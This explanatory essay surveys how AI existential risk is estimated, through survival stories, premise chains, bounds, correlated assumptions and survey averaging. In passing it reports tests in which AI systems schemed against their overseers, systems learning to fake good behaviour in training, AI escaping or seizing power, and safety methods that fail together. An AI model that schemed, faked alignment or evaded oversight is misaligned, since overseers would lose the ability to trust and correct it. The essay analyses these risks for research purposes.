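Moving from 50 to 70 percent is a small change of opinion, but making that change four times amounts to a nearly eightfold discount. The paper argues mainly against the bottom row, and someone can reject it without accepting the top one.

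The case against the bottom row is convincing for some of the stories. A technical plateau would have to last for thousands of years and rule out danger from millions of roughly human-level systems as well as from a superintelligence. The progress METR has measured since 2025 makes such a plateau harder to believe in. Without that story, the moderate optimist's risk doubles to 12.5 percent. A ban would also need nearly every country to join and stay in, although each could gain by leaving.

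Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two of the paper's commentators, suggest that mass unemployment caused by AI could create the political will for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that labour unrest has usually delayed machines without stopping them, as with the Luddites, and that angry workers in one country have little influence over AI policy in another. They mention an exception in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that arose partly from worries about automation.

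The arguments against alignment are less convincing. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts that AI systems may have goals that conflict with ours, but points out that countries also have conflicting goals and don't usually exterminate one another. Saying that power is useful for almost any goal doesn't help the argument much either. A parent needs some money and influence to look after a child, but that doesn't make it wise to pursue more at any cost. Anyone who predicts destruction has to show that AI systems would want power enough to destroy humanity for it.

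Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because they are comparably strong, which people and a superintelligence may not be. They also cite tests in which AI systems schemed against their overseers. But they say they never claimed alignment was very unlikely, and that it is enough for their purposes if one of their arguments lowers its probability by a few percentage points.

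The strong optimist would have to lose a lot of confidence in several of the four stories before the risk reached 5 percent. Lowering alignment alone from 90 to 85 percent raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.015 percent. Even if alignment were certain to fail, the risk would be only 0.1 percent.

The 5 percent is also less alarming than the same figure would be in a forecast for this century, because it covers 2,000 years. Spread evenly, it would come to about a quarter of a percent per century. The danger may well be greatest early on, but that requires a separate argument. Part of the case against oversight is that small chances of failure across many AI systems will build up over time, so it depends on the length of the period.

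### The same sum, with opposite errors

Carlsmith's estimate can be rewritten as a list of six survival stories. His 65 percent for the first premise becomes a 35 percent chance that nobody can build the dangerous kind of AI at an affordable price. The other five premises become stories with chances of 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 percent. The probability that all six fail is still 5.1 percent.

So asking about survival doesn't prevent the habits that can distort an estimate built from a chain of premises. The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is the 1 in 2ⁿ that Soares expects from anyone who tries to sound uncertain about n things, with n equal to four. Merging the four stories into two would raise it to 25 percent. The arithmetic doesn't put the burden of proof on sceptics of the risk, although Cappelen and colleagues say their approach does.

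Omissions bias the two methods' estimates in opposite directions. Carlsmith's premises describe one way a catastrophe could happen, and there are others, so his product can't be greater than the total risk. Humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list of survival stories, so the product of the four failures can't be smaller than the total risk.

### Upper and lower bounds

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using both methods for this reason. Survival stories would give an upper bound on the risk, and arguments for disaster would give a lower bound. If someone's lower bound were above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

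His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of which aren't aligned with human goals. None of them can take over because the others would stop it. AI has not reached a plateau, and people may have no way of disabling the systems. But humanity survives, perhaps for the same reason that no individual human has yet destroyed it: no one is strong enough alone, and large groups bent on destruction are hard to organise.

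Dung argues that adding a final story called "anything else" doesn't fix the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of a set of scenarios defined as the ones nobody has thought of. Broadening an existing story to cover the new case doesn't help either. If a person was picturing human inspectors when estimating the chance of the oversight story, the estimate leaves out the rival AI systems, even if the definition of oversight includes them.

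The original paper does mention rival systems locked in stable conflict, but as an extreme case of oversight. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues are willing to count it as a fifth story. They also offer a simple model of why having many AI systems might be safer than having one. With a single system, everything depends on whether it is aligned. If there are many and they bargain, the aligned ones can secure a share of the world's resources for humanity. But the systems might fight instead, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe made them less capable.

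They accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know why people miss parties from seeing it happen many times, and nobody has seen whether a species survives the arrival of superintelligence.

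But a missing story would have to be likely to change the result much. If a fifth story has a 20 percent chance once the other four have failed, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25 to 5 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the fifth story would need a chance of more than 84 percent.

The larger problem is that "at least 5%" is a lower bound on the risk, while counting survival stories gives an upper bound. Someone arguing for caution needs a lower bound, which a chain like Carlsmith's is better suited to providing. Survival stories are more useful to a sceptic, who needs to show that the risk is no higher than some small number. Citing the superforecasters' 0.2 percent for Carlsmith's six premises as reassurance is the opposite mistake, because that figure leaves out every other route to disaster.

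Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions the upper bound. Some risks are abrupt, like a nuclear war, but others accumulate, as when banks held less and less cash until a shock they would once have absorbed caused a financial crisis. If AI with ordinary capabilities could gradually weaken governments and economies in this way, a technical plateau wouldn't guarantee survival, and the true risk could be higher than the product of the four failure probabilities.

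Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI that can cause extinction, even slowly, has not reached a plateau by their definition. This keeps the formula valid but doesn't correct the estimates people put into it. Someone who thinks only of superintelligence and gives technical plateau a 50 percent chance has probably put it too high, just as someone who forgets about rival AI systems has put oversight too low. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build powerful AI before anyone succeeds, which none of the four stories covers.

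Published estimates are rarely good enough to serve as bounds. A product of probabilities is a bound only if the probabilities are accurate or their errors lie in the right direction. Cutting each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a fifth divides their product by nearly four, so if he slightly overestimated each one, his "lower bound" could easily exceed the true risk.

Dung's test is informative only when one person answers both questions about the same outcome. Combining Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.1 percent with the imaginary moderate optimist's 6.25 percent would give a narrow range, but Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, which is above the supposed upper bound. By Dung's test something must be wrong, but the two figures conflict only because they come from two people who disagree.

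The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, comes closer to doing this. His figures for the six premises multiply to 30 percent, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35 to 40 percent, so the omitted routes added 5 to 10 percentage points. He didn't list survival stories, so he has a lower bound but no upper bound to compare it with.

Sometimes it isn't clear which kind of bound an estimate is. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent comes from a list of safeguards, so it ought to be an upper bound, but Harms objected that it left out dangers the safeguards wouldn't stop. Other breakdowns start from the total. Growiec and Prettner divide p(doom) into four components, but they knew of no expert estimates for any of them and made rough guesses guided by the experts' overall figures, so the components can't be used as an independent check on the total.

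### Several routes to disaster

A risk is conjunctive when disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive when any one of several routes leads to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives a limit for each kind. A conjunctive disaster is at most as likely as its least likely condition, and a disjunctive disaster is at least as likely as its most likely route.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that terrorists use AI to cause a catastrophe, a 20 percent chance that an AI system seizes power, and a 30 percent chance that people gradually lose control of their institutions to AI. Adding these gives a 60 percent risk of at least one disaster, which is right only if no two can happen together. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, warns that his scenarios overlap, since an AI that had gradually gained power might later find a way to gain much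 more. If the three disasters are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4 percent, so the risk of at least one is 49.6 percent. If the two less likely disasters happen only in worlds where the third also happens, the risk is 30 percent.

Doubt weakens such an argument much less than it weakens a chain. If the routes are independent, a reader who rejects the 30 percent route entirely still gets a risk of 28 percent, whereas rejecting one step of a chain reduces the total to zero. Dividing all three probabilities by ten reduces the risk to 5.9 percent, about an eighth of its original value. In a chain of three steps, the same cuts would divide the total by a thousand.

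But the extra routes also make each remedy less effective. A perfect defence against an AI seizing power would lower the total from 49.6 to 37 percent, or by 12.6 points instead of 20, because some of the people it saved would fall victim to one of the other disasters. A long list of dangers therefore raises the baseline risk but lowers the share of it that any single measure can remove, so it supports acting in general more strongly than it supports any particular measure.

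A remedy for one danger can make another worse. Boaz Barak's essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the best AI models to governments and trusted companies. This could keep the models from terrorists but also help a small group dominate everyone else. Survival stories can conflict in the same way. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a safety method that prevents an AI accident may also prevent the public alarm that would have led to a ban.

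Barak sorts the bad outcomes into misuse, loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many lesser problems combine. He guesses that if things go badly, the hot mess will be the cause. If he gives that category more than half of the probability, a lower bound built from the other four would be less than half of the total risk. But Dung's objection to catch-all survival stories applies equally to catch-all disasters, because it is hard to estimate the probability of "a combination of everything". Barak also counts outcomes much less severe than extinction as bad, so his guess is little evidence about how humanity might die out.

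#### Alternatives within a step

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) mainly argues that people judge one detailed story about AI and forget its alternatives. In the familiar story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala agrees with critics that so many details make this story unlikely, but he argues that most of them can be replaced. The AI needn't be superintelligent if it is good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. It needn't escape if its owners release it to make money, or if a company follows its advice so faithfully that it is effectively in charge. There could also be many AI systems instead of one.

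This matters most for estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps, because each step may happen in more than one way. Suppose a disaster requires an AI to become dangerously capable and to gain the freedom to act. If a forecaster thinks of only one way for each to happen, with a 20 percent chance, the total is 4 percent. If there are three independent ways for each, all with a 20 percent chance, each step has about a 49 percent chance and the total is about 24 percent. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar point about a single premise, that AI could quickly outperform people at science and engineering. It lists several advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and considers any one of them sufficient.

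However, the alternatives count toward the same estimate only if they lead to the same outcome. Some of Sotala's scenarios involve AI systems that could kill at least ten million people, his threshold for a catastrophe. In one, several weak AI systems rebel early to act before stronger rivals do, and people contain them after terrible damage. He suggests that such a disaster could destabilise the world enough to make a worse one more likely. That is plausible, but the worse disaster would still have to happen, so the probability of ten million deaths can't simply be added to an estimate of the probability of extinction.

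#### Everything that has to go right

Soares goes further and argues that survival requires a long chain of successes. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent and gave three groups of reasons. At least one careful organisation has to have enough time, without clumsy government interference. Researchers have to foresee and solve every lethal technical problem. The organisation that builds the AI has to recognise real solutions, notice warning signs and keep its methods from leaking.

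He gives no probabilities for the separate items. He admits that a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, and that success in one can make up for failure in another. Both facts raise the chance of survival above the product of the items' separate chances.

This looks like the opposite of the survival-story method, in which one success is enough. The two are compatible if each survival story has requirements of its own. If each of the four stories has a 70 percent chance, the risk is 0.8 percent. If each story instead needs three separate things to go right, each with a 70 percent chance, the story's chance falls to 34 percent and the risk rises to 18.6 percent. Soares's list mostly describes what it would take to build safe AI in time. It is much less informative about bans or technical plateaus, so it can't establish a 90 percent risk unless those stories are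 very unlikely.

One commenter found another gap in the argument, which assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but doesn't list this as a premise. Safety may fail in many ways, but each failure leads to ruin only if the AI also has a goal incompatible with human survival and is strong enough to achieve it.

Lifland objects that Carlsmith's question, "Will a catastrophe occur?", leads readers to imagine a particular AI system seizing power and to judge how likely that is. They may overlook how many developers could build such a system, and the need for a lasting situation in which none of them releases a dangerous one. He draws a comparison with board games, in which players think about the positions that would put them on course to win as well as the disasters to avoid. If ten developers each had an independent 95 percent chance of staying safe, there would be a 40 percent chance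 that at least one of them failed.

Carlsmith agreed that this lasting state was important, but thought a question about good futures in general would cover too much, including misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland also reached 30 percent using Carlsmith's six premises, which suggests that careful forecasters can overcome the framing.

Counting the occasions for disaster also matters in regulation. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, governments should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. New AI systems may each add too little risk to count but together add a great deal. The principle then permits each release but forbids the series, and it doesn't determine whether to judge the releases separately or together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an ideal regulator would consider how each year's development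 makes the next year's more likely, and would impose a ban at some point.

### A tree of scenarios

A third way to break up the risk is to divide all possible futures into groups that don't overlap. Sean Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tool that does this, which a team built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Users choose a danger and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and enter their own probabilities.

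The tree first separates worlds in which AI makes the danger worse from worlds in which it doesn't. It divides the first group by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, then divides the single-AI branch by whether the system has any internal model of the danger. A simple missile detector that controls a country's nuclear weapons would have none. Systems with such a model either expect the disaster or cause it by mistake. At each division, the tool multiplies the chance of each group of worlds by the risk in that group and adds the two products, as Ord and colleagues do for sound and flawed arguments. Because the groups cover every possibility exactly once, the result is an estimate of the risk itself, not an upper or lower bound.

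A tree also behaves differently when people choose middling numbers. At even chances, four survival stories give a risk of 6.25 percent, while four independent routes to disaster give about 94 percent. A tree in which every number is 50 percent gives 50 percent, however many branches it has. A user who enters those numbers learns nothing about AI from the result, but it does show that adding branches doesn't by itself push the total up or down.

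The tool's sensitivity analysis calculates how much the final answer changes for a small change in each number. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI makes the danger worse, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent in those worlds, and that it is 1 percent in the others. The total risk is 6.4 percent. Raising the 10 percent by one point adds 0.6 points to the total. Raising the 60 percent by one point adds only 0.09, because it moves one point of probability from worlds with a 1 percent risk to worlds with a 10 percent risk. If both numbers are about equally uncertain, this user has more to gain from studying how dangerous the bad worlds are than how likely they are. If the user is confident of the 10 percent but has no idea about the 60, the opposite could be true.

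For that reason the tool also accepts ranges. One setting puts every number at its most extreme value. With that setting, Cappelen and colleagues' "hesitant pessimist", who gives each of the four survival stories a chance of between 5 and 25 percent, would get a risk of between 32 and 81 percent. (The paper mistakenly gives the lower figure as 24 percent.) Those extremes require all four chances to be at the same end of their ranges. The other setting draws each number independently in a simulation, which usually gives a narrower range.

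Another feature compares two people and finds the numbers that account for most of their disagreement. In Herrington's example, A puts the risk from multiple AI systems at 10 percent and B puts it at 15. Adopting B's figure would raise A's total risk by 2.2 percentage points, so A gives worlds with multiple AI systems a weight of about 44 percent. Agreeing on one number can also widen the gap between two people's totals, if it is the only number on which the person with the higher total was more optimistic.

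The tree's makers had assumed that a dangerous AI would want the disaster. Building the last division made them consider a powerful and otherwise well-behaved system that causes one by mistake, and they now think this considerably more likely than they did before. Several readers found the divisions about an AI's internal model irrelevant to their own views. They wanted to enter the chance that present safety methods will work, that AI will improve suddenly, or that governments will agree on a strong treaty. The sensitivity analysis can't measure how much those questions matter, because the tree doesn't include them.

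## Assumptions that stand or fall together

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. That is roughly the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,500, multiplied by itself. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains that the multiplication is wrong because cot deaths tend to run in families, perhaps through shared genes or surroundings. If a family that had lost one baby had a 1 in 100 chance of losing another, the chance of two deaths would be 1 in 850,000. Clark won her appeal in 2003.

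Anyone who estimates AI risk by multiplying probabilities can mistakenly treat the underlying assumptions as independent. These assumptions are often correlated, meaning that they tend to be true or false together, usually because they share a cause.

### What a shared cause does to the total

Suppose four layers of safety protect humanity from disaster, and each has a 50 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, all four fail 6.25 percent of the time, the moderate optimist's figure in the table of survival stories. Now suppose every layer depends on how hard AI is to control. Control is equally likely to be hard, in which case each layer fails 90 percent of the time, or easy, in which case each fails 10 percent of the time. Each layer still fails half the time overall. But all four fail 65.6 percent of the time when control is hard and 0.01 percent of the time when it is easy,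 so the overall chance of disaster is 32.8 percent.

| Chance that each layer fails, if control is hard / easy | All four fail | All six fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 60% / 40% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| 70% / 30% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| 90% / 10% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
| 100% / 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the 70/30 row, the correlation between any two failures is only 0.16, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always happen together, but it still doubles the risk with four layers and nearly quadruples it with six. The last column also applies to a chain of six premises, such as Carlsmith's, if each has an even chance of being true. The calculation is the same as for the political candidate who was either strong or weak.

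Multiplying the steps still gives the right overall probability if each step's probability takes the earlier failures into account. In the 90/10 case, the first layer has a 50 percent chance of failing. Once it has failed, control is 90 percent likely to be hard, so the second layer's chance of failing is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. For the third and fourth layers it is 89 and 90 percent. Multiplying these four numbers gives 32.8 percent. It is easy to enter 50 percent four times by mistake, because each layer, considered on its own, does fail 50 percent of the time.

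Correlation has the opposite effect when any one of several routes is enough to cause disaster. Four independent routes with a 50 percent chance each give a 94 percent chance of disaster, but with the 90/10 split the chance is only 67 percent. Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore understate the risk from a chain of conditions and overstate the risk from a set of alternative routes.

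The same correction applies to the five routes to catastrophe that all require AI systems to pursue long-term goals of their own. Suppose each route has a 20 percent chance. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 67 percent, and a reader who rejected four of them would still be left with 20 percent. But suppose there is a 25 percent chance that AI systems pursue such goals, and each route has an 80 percent chance if they do. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now just under 25 percent, so the last four routes add only about five percentage points to the first. A reader who thinks such goals are a tenth as likely can divide the total by ten without examining the routes.

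### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

AI companies increasingly plan to use several imperfect safeguards at once, a strategy that engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this strategy depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, all ten fail in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10 percent of the time, and the last nine add no protection.

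To see which extreme is nearer the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models: people rate the model's answers, another AI rates them, or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI becomes much more capable, or does so suddenly.
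- Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be hardly easier than doing it.
- Systems apply what they learned in safety training in dangerous ways when they meet new situations.

Other methods share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai find that only one of the seven conditions, the last of those five, is a clear weakness of both methods, so they recommend research on combining the two.

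The paper's analysis rests on judgement, as the paper acknowledges, and it isn't always consistent. Its table lists no weakness to deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, but its discussion says the method may be prone to both. The paper also marks weaknesses as present or absent without estimating how likely each condition is, though the total risk depends heavily on those probabilities. If there is a 1 percent chance of something that would defeat all ten safeguards at once, the risk can't be lower than 1 percent, which is 100 million times the figure for independent safeguards. With three safeguards in place the risk would already be about 1.07 percent, so the other seven would barely reduce it.

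Adding a less reliable safeguard can reduce risk more than adding a more reliable one, if its failures are unrelated to those of the safeguard already in place. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, reduces the risk of complete failure from 10 percent to 5 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time for unrelated reasons reduces it to 3 percent.

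Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies a similar argument to the four survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi starts by giving oversight a 50 percent chance of success and supposes that half of this chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment has failed, those methods have failed too, which leaves oversight with a 25 percent chance. The risk of doom then rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent, an increase of 50 percent, not roughly 33 percent as Grossi writes. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which works through a ban on powerful AI. By the time oversight is needed, the ban has failed as well, so only a third of the original chance remains and the risk is 10.4 percent.

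Cappelen and colleagues had already asked for the chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails, so Grossi has corrected a likely mistake in filling in the formula, not the formula itself. The direction of his correction is more trustworthy than its size, which depends on how he divides up the methods of oversight. He gives each kind an equal share, a rule he admits is controversial. If he had counted human inspectors and controls on computer chips as two separate kinds, alongside oversight by aligned AI, two-thirds of the original chance would have remained and the risk would have been 8.3 percent.

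His other argument is that *trying* one safeguard can weaken another. He suggests that research on nuclear power slowed so much after accidents such as Chernobyl that people still depend on older and less safe reactors. Similarly, a ban on AI research that eventually failed might leave safety researchers far behind the systems they had to control. The survival-story formula can show when this would matter. Suppose each of the other three stories has an even chance of coming true. Without any attempt at a ban, the risk is 12.5 percent. An attempt with an even chance of success lowers it to 6.25 percent if failure does no harm, and to 9.4 percent if failure halves the chance that oversight works. If failure also halves the chance of alignment, the risk is 14.1 percent, which is worse than not trying. Grossi gives no evidence that a failed ban would do that much harm, and one that bought several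 years for safety research might help instead.

### One survey and six answers

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, is the most ambitious attempt to account for uncertainty about every step at once. It adapts Carlsmith's argument to estimate the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe if somebody builds AGI. Froolow asked six questions of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The average probabilities they gave ranged from 57 percent, that an AI's bid for power would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone, to 97 percent, that there would be strong incentives to build and use AGI. The six averages multiply to 18.7 percent.

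Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each multiplied together one randomly chosen answer to each question, usually from six different people. The headline result was a risk of 1.6 percent, and about half of the simulations gave a risk below 3 percent. The Future Fund, a philanthropy whose essay contest Froolow was entering, had named 3 percent as a figure low enough to change its plans.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the usual estimates suggest there should be many civilisations. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilisations and an even chance of none, the average is five billion, but it would be no surprise to find none, so the average is a poor guide to the chance that there are any. Froolow argues that AI risk is similar. One very low probability in a chain makes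 the product very low, and no high probability can make up for it, because even 100 percent leaves the product unchanged.

That is true of each simulated world, but it doesn't make the overall probability low. Unlike the average number of aliens, the average of several possible risks is the overall risk. Froolow instead summarised the 5,000 results by the geometric mean of their odds. This means converting each probability to odds (20 percent becomes 1 to 4), multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability.

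The geometric mean of the odds is the wrong summary for a decision, as an example Froolow gave in reply to critics shows. A house has a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician called Smith wired it, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. Suppose Smith wired 200 of 1,000 houses. About 100 of his houses and 8 of the others will catch fire in a year, so an insurer should charge for a risk of 10.8 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5 percent, and an insurer who charged for that would soon go bankrupt. Some forecasters recommend this average for combining several experts' opinions about one event, where it has often been more accurate than the simple average. But Froolow presents the simulations as worlds we might be living in, and about 5 percent of them have a risk of at least 50 percent. Those worlds alone add at least about 2.5 percentage points to the average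 risk, which is more than the headline figure.

The simple average of the simulations is about 9.7 percent, and several critics said this should have been the headline. When draws are independent, this figure should equal the product of the simple averages for each step. The essay gives a higher product, 18.7 percent, because the "averages" in its table are also geometric means of odds. These give a lot of weight to near-certain answers, and many respondents were nearly certain of some steps. If three people say 99, 99 and 50 percent, the simple average is 83 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 96 percent. Froolow later multiplied the simple averages and got 9.7 percent, in line with the simulations.

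| Calculation from the same survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Simple average for each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Mix respondents at random, then take the simple average | 9.7% |
| Mix respondents at random, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the simple average | 17.3% |
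| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The apparent fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes largely from how Froolow averaged, since there is no fall with simple averages at both stages. The geometric mean of odds raised the figures for single steps, where most answers were high, and lowered the total when applied to the products, where most results were low.

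### What mixing the respondents does

In the last four rows of the table, the simple average is 17.3 percent when each person's answers are kept together and 9.7 percent when different people's answers are mixed, though a few missing answers account for some of the difference. The six-layer column of the first table shows an extreme case. If half the respondents give 90 percent for every step and the other half give 10 percent, their own totals average 26.6 percent, but random mixtures of their answers average 1.6 percent.

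Only 10 of Froolow's 42 respondents, or 24 percent, gave any answer below 10 percent. They gave 19 such answers in total, and ten of those came from three people. The simulation spreads these answers out, so at least 37 percent of the simulated worlds contain one. This creates many worlds in which one step is very unlikely and the others are quite likely, a combination that a smaller share of respondents believed in. When Froolow removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, even the headline figure rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent.

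Froolow acknowledges in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle" to correlated answers, but later judged an error of about half tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for an argument with a large margin, but if the margin is 1.5, halving the risk reverses the decision.

Mixing the answers would be an improvement if the correlation came from the respondents' moods rather than from the world. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspects that it sometimes comes from mood. His suspicion began with a survey in which climate experts who expected severe damage and had little faith in present efforts to cut emissions were *more* opposed to artificially cooling the planet. They might have been expected to want another option. He suggests that people first decide how bad things will be and then answer every question to match. He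 lists nine questions about AI, including how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach a machine good values, and how hard it is to design and enforce rules for AI research. He thinks it would be surprising if one person had good reasons to be gloomy about all nine.

Heninger admits that he has no good evidence for this. He checked a few pairs of answers in a survey of machine learning researchers and found no obvious correlation, though those respondents weren't specialists in AI safety. In Froolow's survey, the correlations were somewhat stronger than chance, and most involved how hard alignment is. That looks more like a disagreement about AI than general optimism or pessimism, but 42 people are too few to be sure. A better survey would ask each person for the probability of a later step twice, once assuming alignment proved easy and once assuming it proved hard. The difference between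 the two answers would show how much of the correlation each person could defend.

### Finding out which world we are in

Froolow's main recommendation holds despite these objections. The best policy if the risk is high may be a bad one if the risk is low, so it's valuable to find out which is true before choosing.

Suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.2 percent, an average of 10.1 percent, and a three-year delay would halve it in either case. On Barnett's figures, a delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points a year, so a three-year delay has to lower it by 3.75 points. This delay lowers the risk by 10 points if the risk is 20 percent, but by only 0.1 points if it is 0.2 percent. Someone who has to decide without knowing more should choose the delay, because the average reduction is 5.05 points, for a net gain of 1.3. Someone who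 could find out first would delay only if the risk were 20 percent, and the average net gain would be 3.1 points, so knowing the risk more than doubles the value of the option to delay.

Froolow thinks the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power. The self-described experts put the chance of failure at 76 percent and the whole group put it at 57 percent, the only question on which their answers differed much. If people have at least a 60 percent chance of containing such a system, most of the remaining simulated worlds are fairly safe. Containment is a reasonable research priority, but the survey can't establish how dangerous or safe the possible worlds are. Someone might answer 50 percent because they think the outcome really could go either way. Someone else might be sure that containment is either almost impossible or almost certain to work,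 without knowing which, and also answer 50 percent. Froolow's data can't distinguish these two answers, although only the second person would expect to learn much from research.

The two people should also differ about how much they can change the outcome. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two campaigns for a bill in a city council. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already taken a side and most members will follow, but the campaigners don't know which side it is. The bill has an even chance of passing in both cases, but lobbying a few members is more likely to help in the first.

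Forethought turns this into a model by supposing that a given amount of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, α, wherever they start. If p is the true chance of success, the gain from a little effort is αp(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and almost nothing near 0 or 100. When p is uncertain, the expected gain is

α × [m(1 − m) − variance of p]

where m is the average of p. If p is certainly 50 percent, the gain is 0.25α. If it is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the variance is 0.16 and the gain falls to 0.09α, a loss of 64 percent. Forethought's own subject is the chance that humanity, if it survives, goes on to a future nearly as good as possible, and there the best-guess penalty was about 60 percent. The essay calls this small beside the other uncertainties. For the worlds with risks of 20 and 0.2 percent, the same formula gives a penalty of only 11 percent,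 because effort still has a large effect in the dangerous one. The model assumes, however, that effort is equally effective in every world, and for AI that may be the least plausible part.

### When the largest risks are the hardest to reduce

If AI is hard to make safe, the risk is high and safety research achieves little. If it is easy, research achieves a lot but there is little risk to remove. Multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness of research can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how much risk research removes.

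| | Risk | Share of it the programme removes | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02 points |
| Safer world | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02 points |
| Average | 10.1% | 5.05% | 0.02 points |
| Product of the averages | | | 0.51 points |

The programme lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points in either world, so that is its expected effect. Multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness gives a figure about 25 times larger. That figure describes a world that nobody believes in, with about half the dangerous world's risk and half the safer world's effectiveness. An argument that relied on this figure and seemed to have a margin of 20 would really have a margin of about 0.8, even before the reader doubted any of its assumptions.

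The average of p × r, the risk times the share of it that can be removed, equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which measures how far p and r rise and fall together. Here the covariance is negative and almost cancels the product of the averages. Jones's simulations drew p and r independently, which sets the covariance to zero.

The correlation could also go the other way. If the risk is high because companies neglect precautions that would work well, the dangerous world is also the one where a remedy does the most good. Swapping the two effectiveness figures in the table gives an average reduction of 1.0 point, about twice the product of the averages. With two equally likely worlds, multiplying averages can understate the benefit by at most a factor of two, but it can overstate it without limit. Anyone proposing a remedy should therefore explain why the risk is high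 in the dangerous worlds and whether the remedy would work there.

The stakes can also be correlated with the risk. According to a summary of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If the danger is the same in every century, a high risk now also means that humanity is unlikely to last long, so there is less future to save. Surviving this century is worth about five centuries of human life on average, counting this one, if the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 100 if it is 1 percent. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 20 times as much in the safer case. The argument loses its force if the danger from AI is temporary, because survivors could then expect a long future. It also matters little to an economist like Jones, whose main case counts only people alive today.

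### Discounting the cause once

Three causes run through most arguments about AI risk.

| Shared cause | What becomes more likely | What happens to remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes very powerful | Failures do great damage, and people can't reverse them | Methods that rely on people checking AI's work stop working |
| AI improves very fast | Dangerous systems arrive before safety methods are ready, with few warnings | Slow research comes too late |
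| Institutions react badly | Companies cut corners, and nobody shuts systems down after a near miss | Treaties fail, and developers leave good methods unused |

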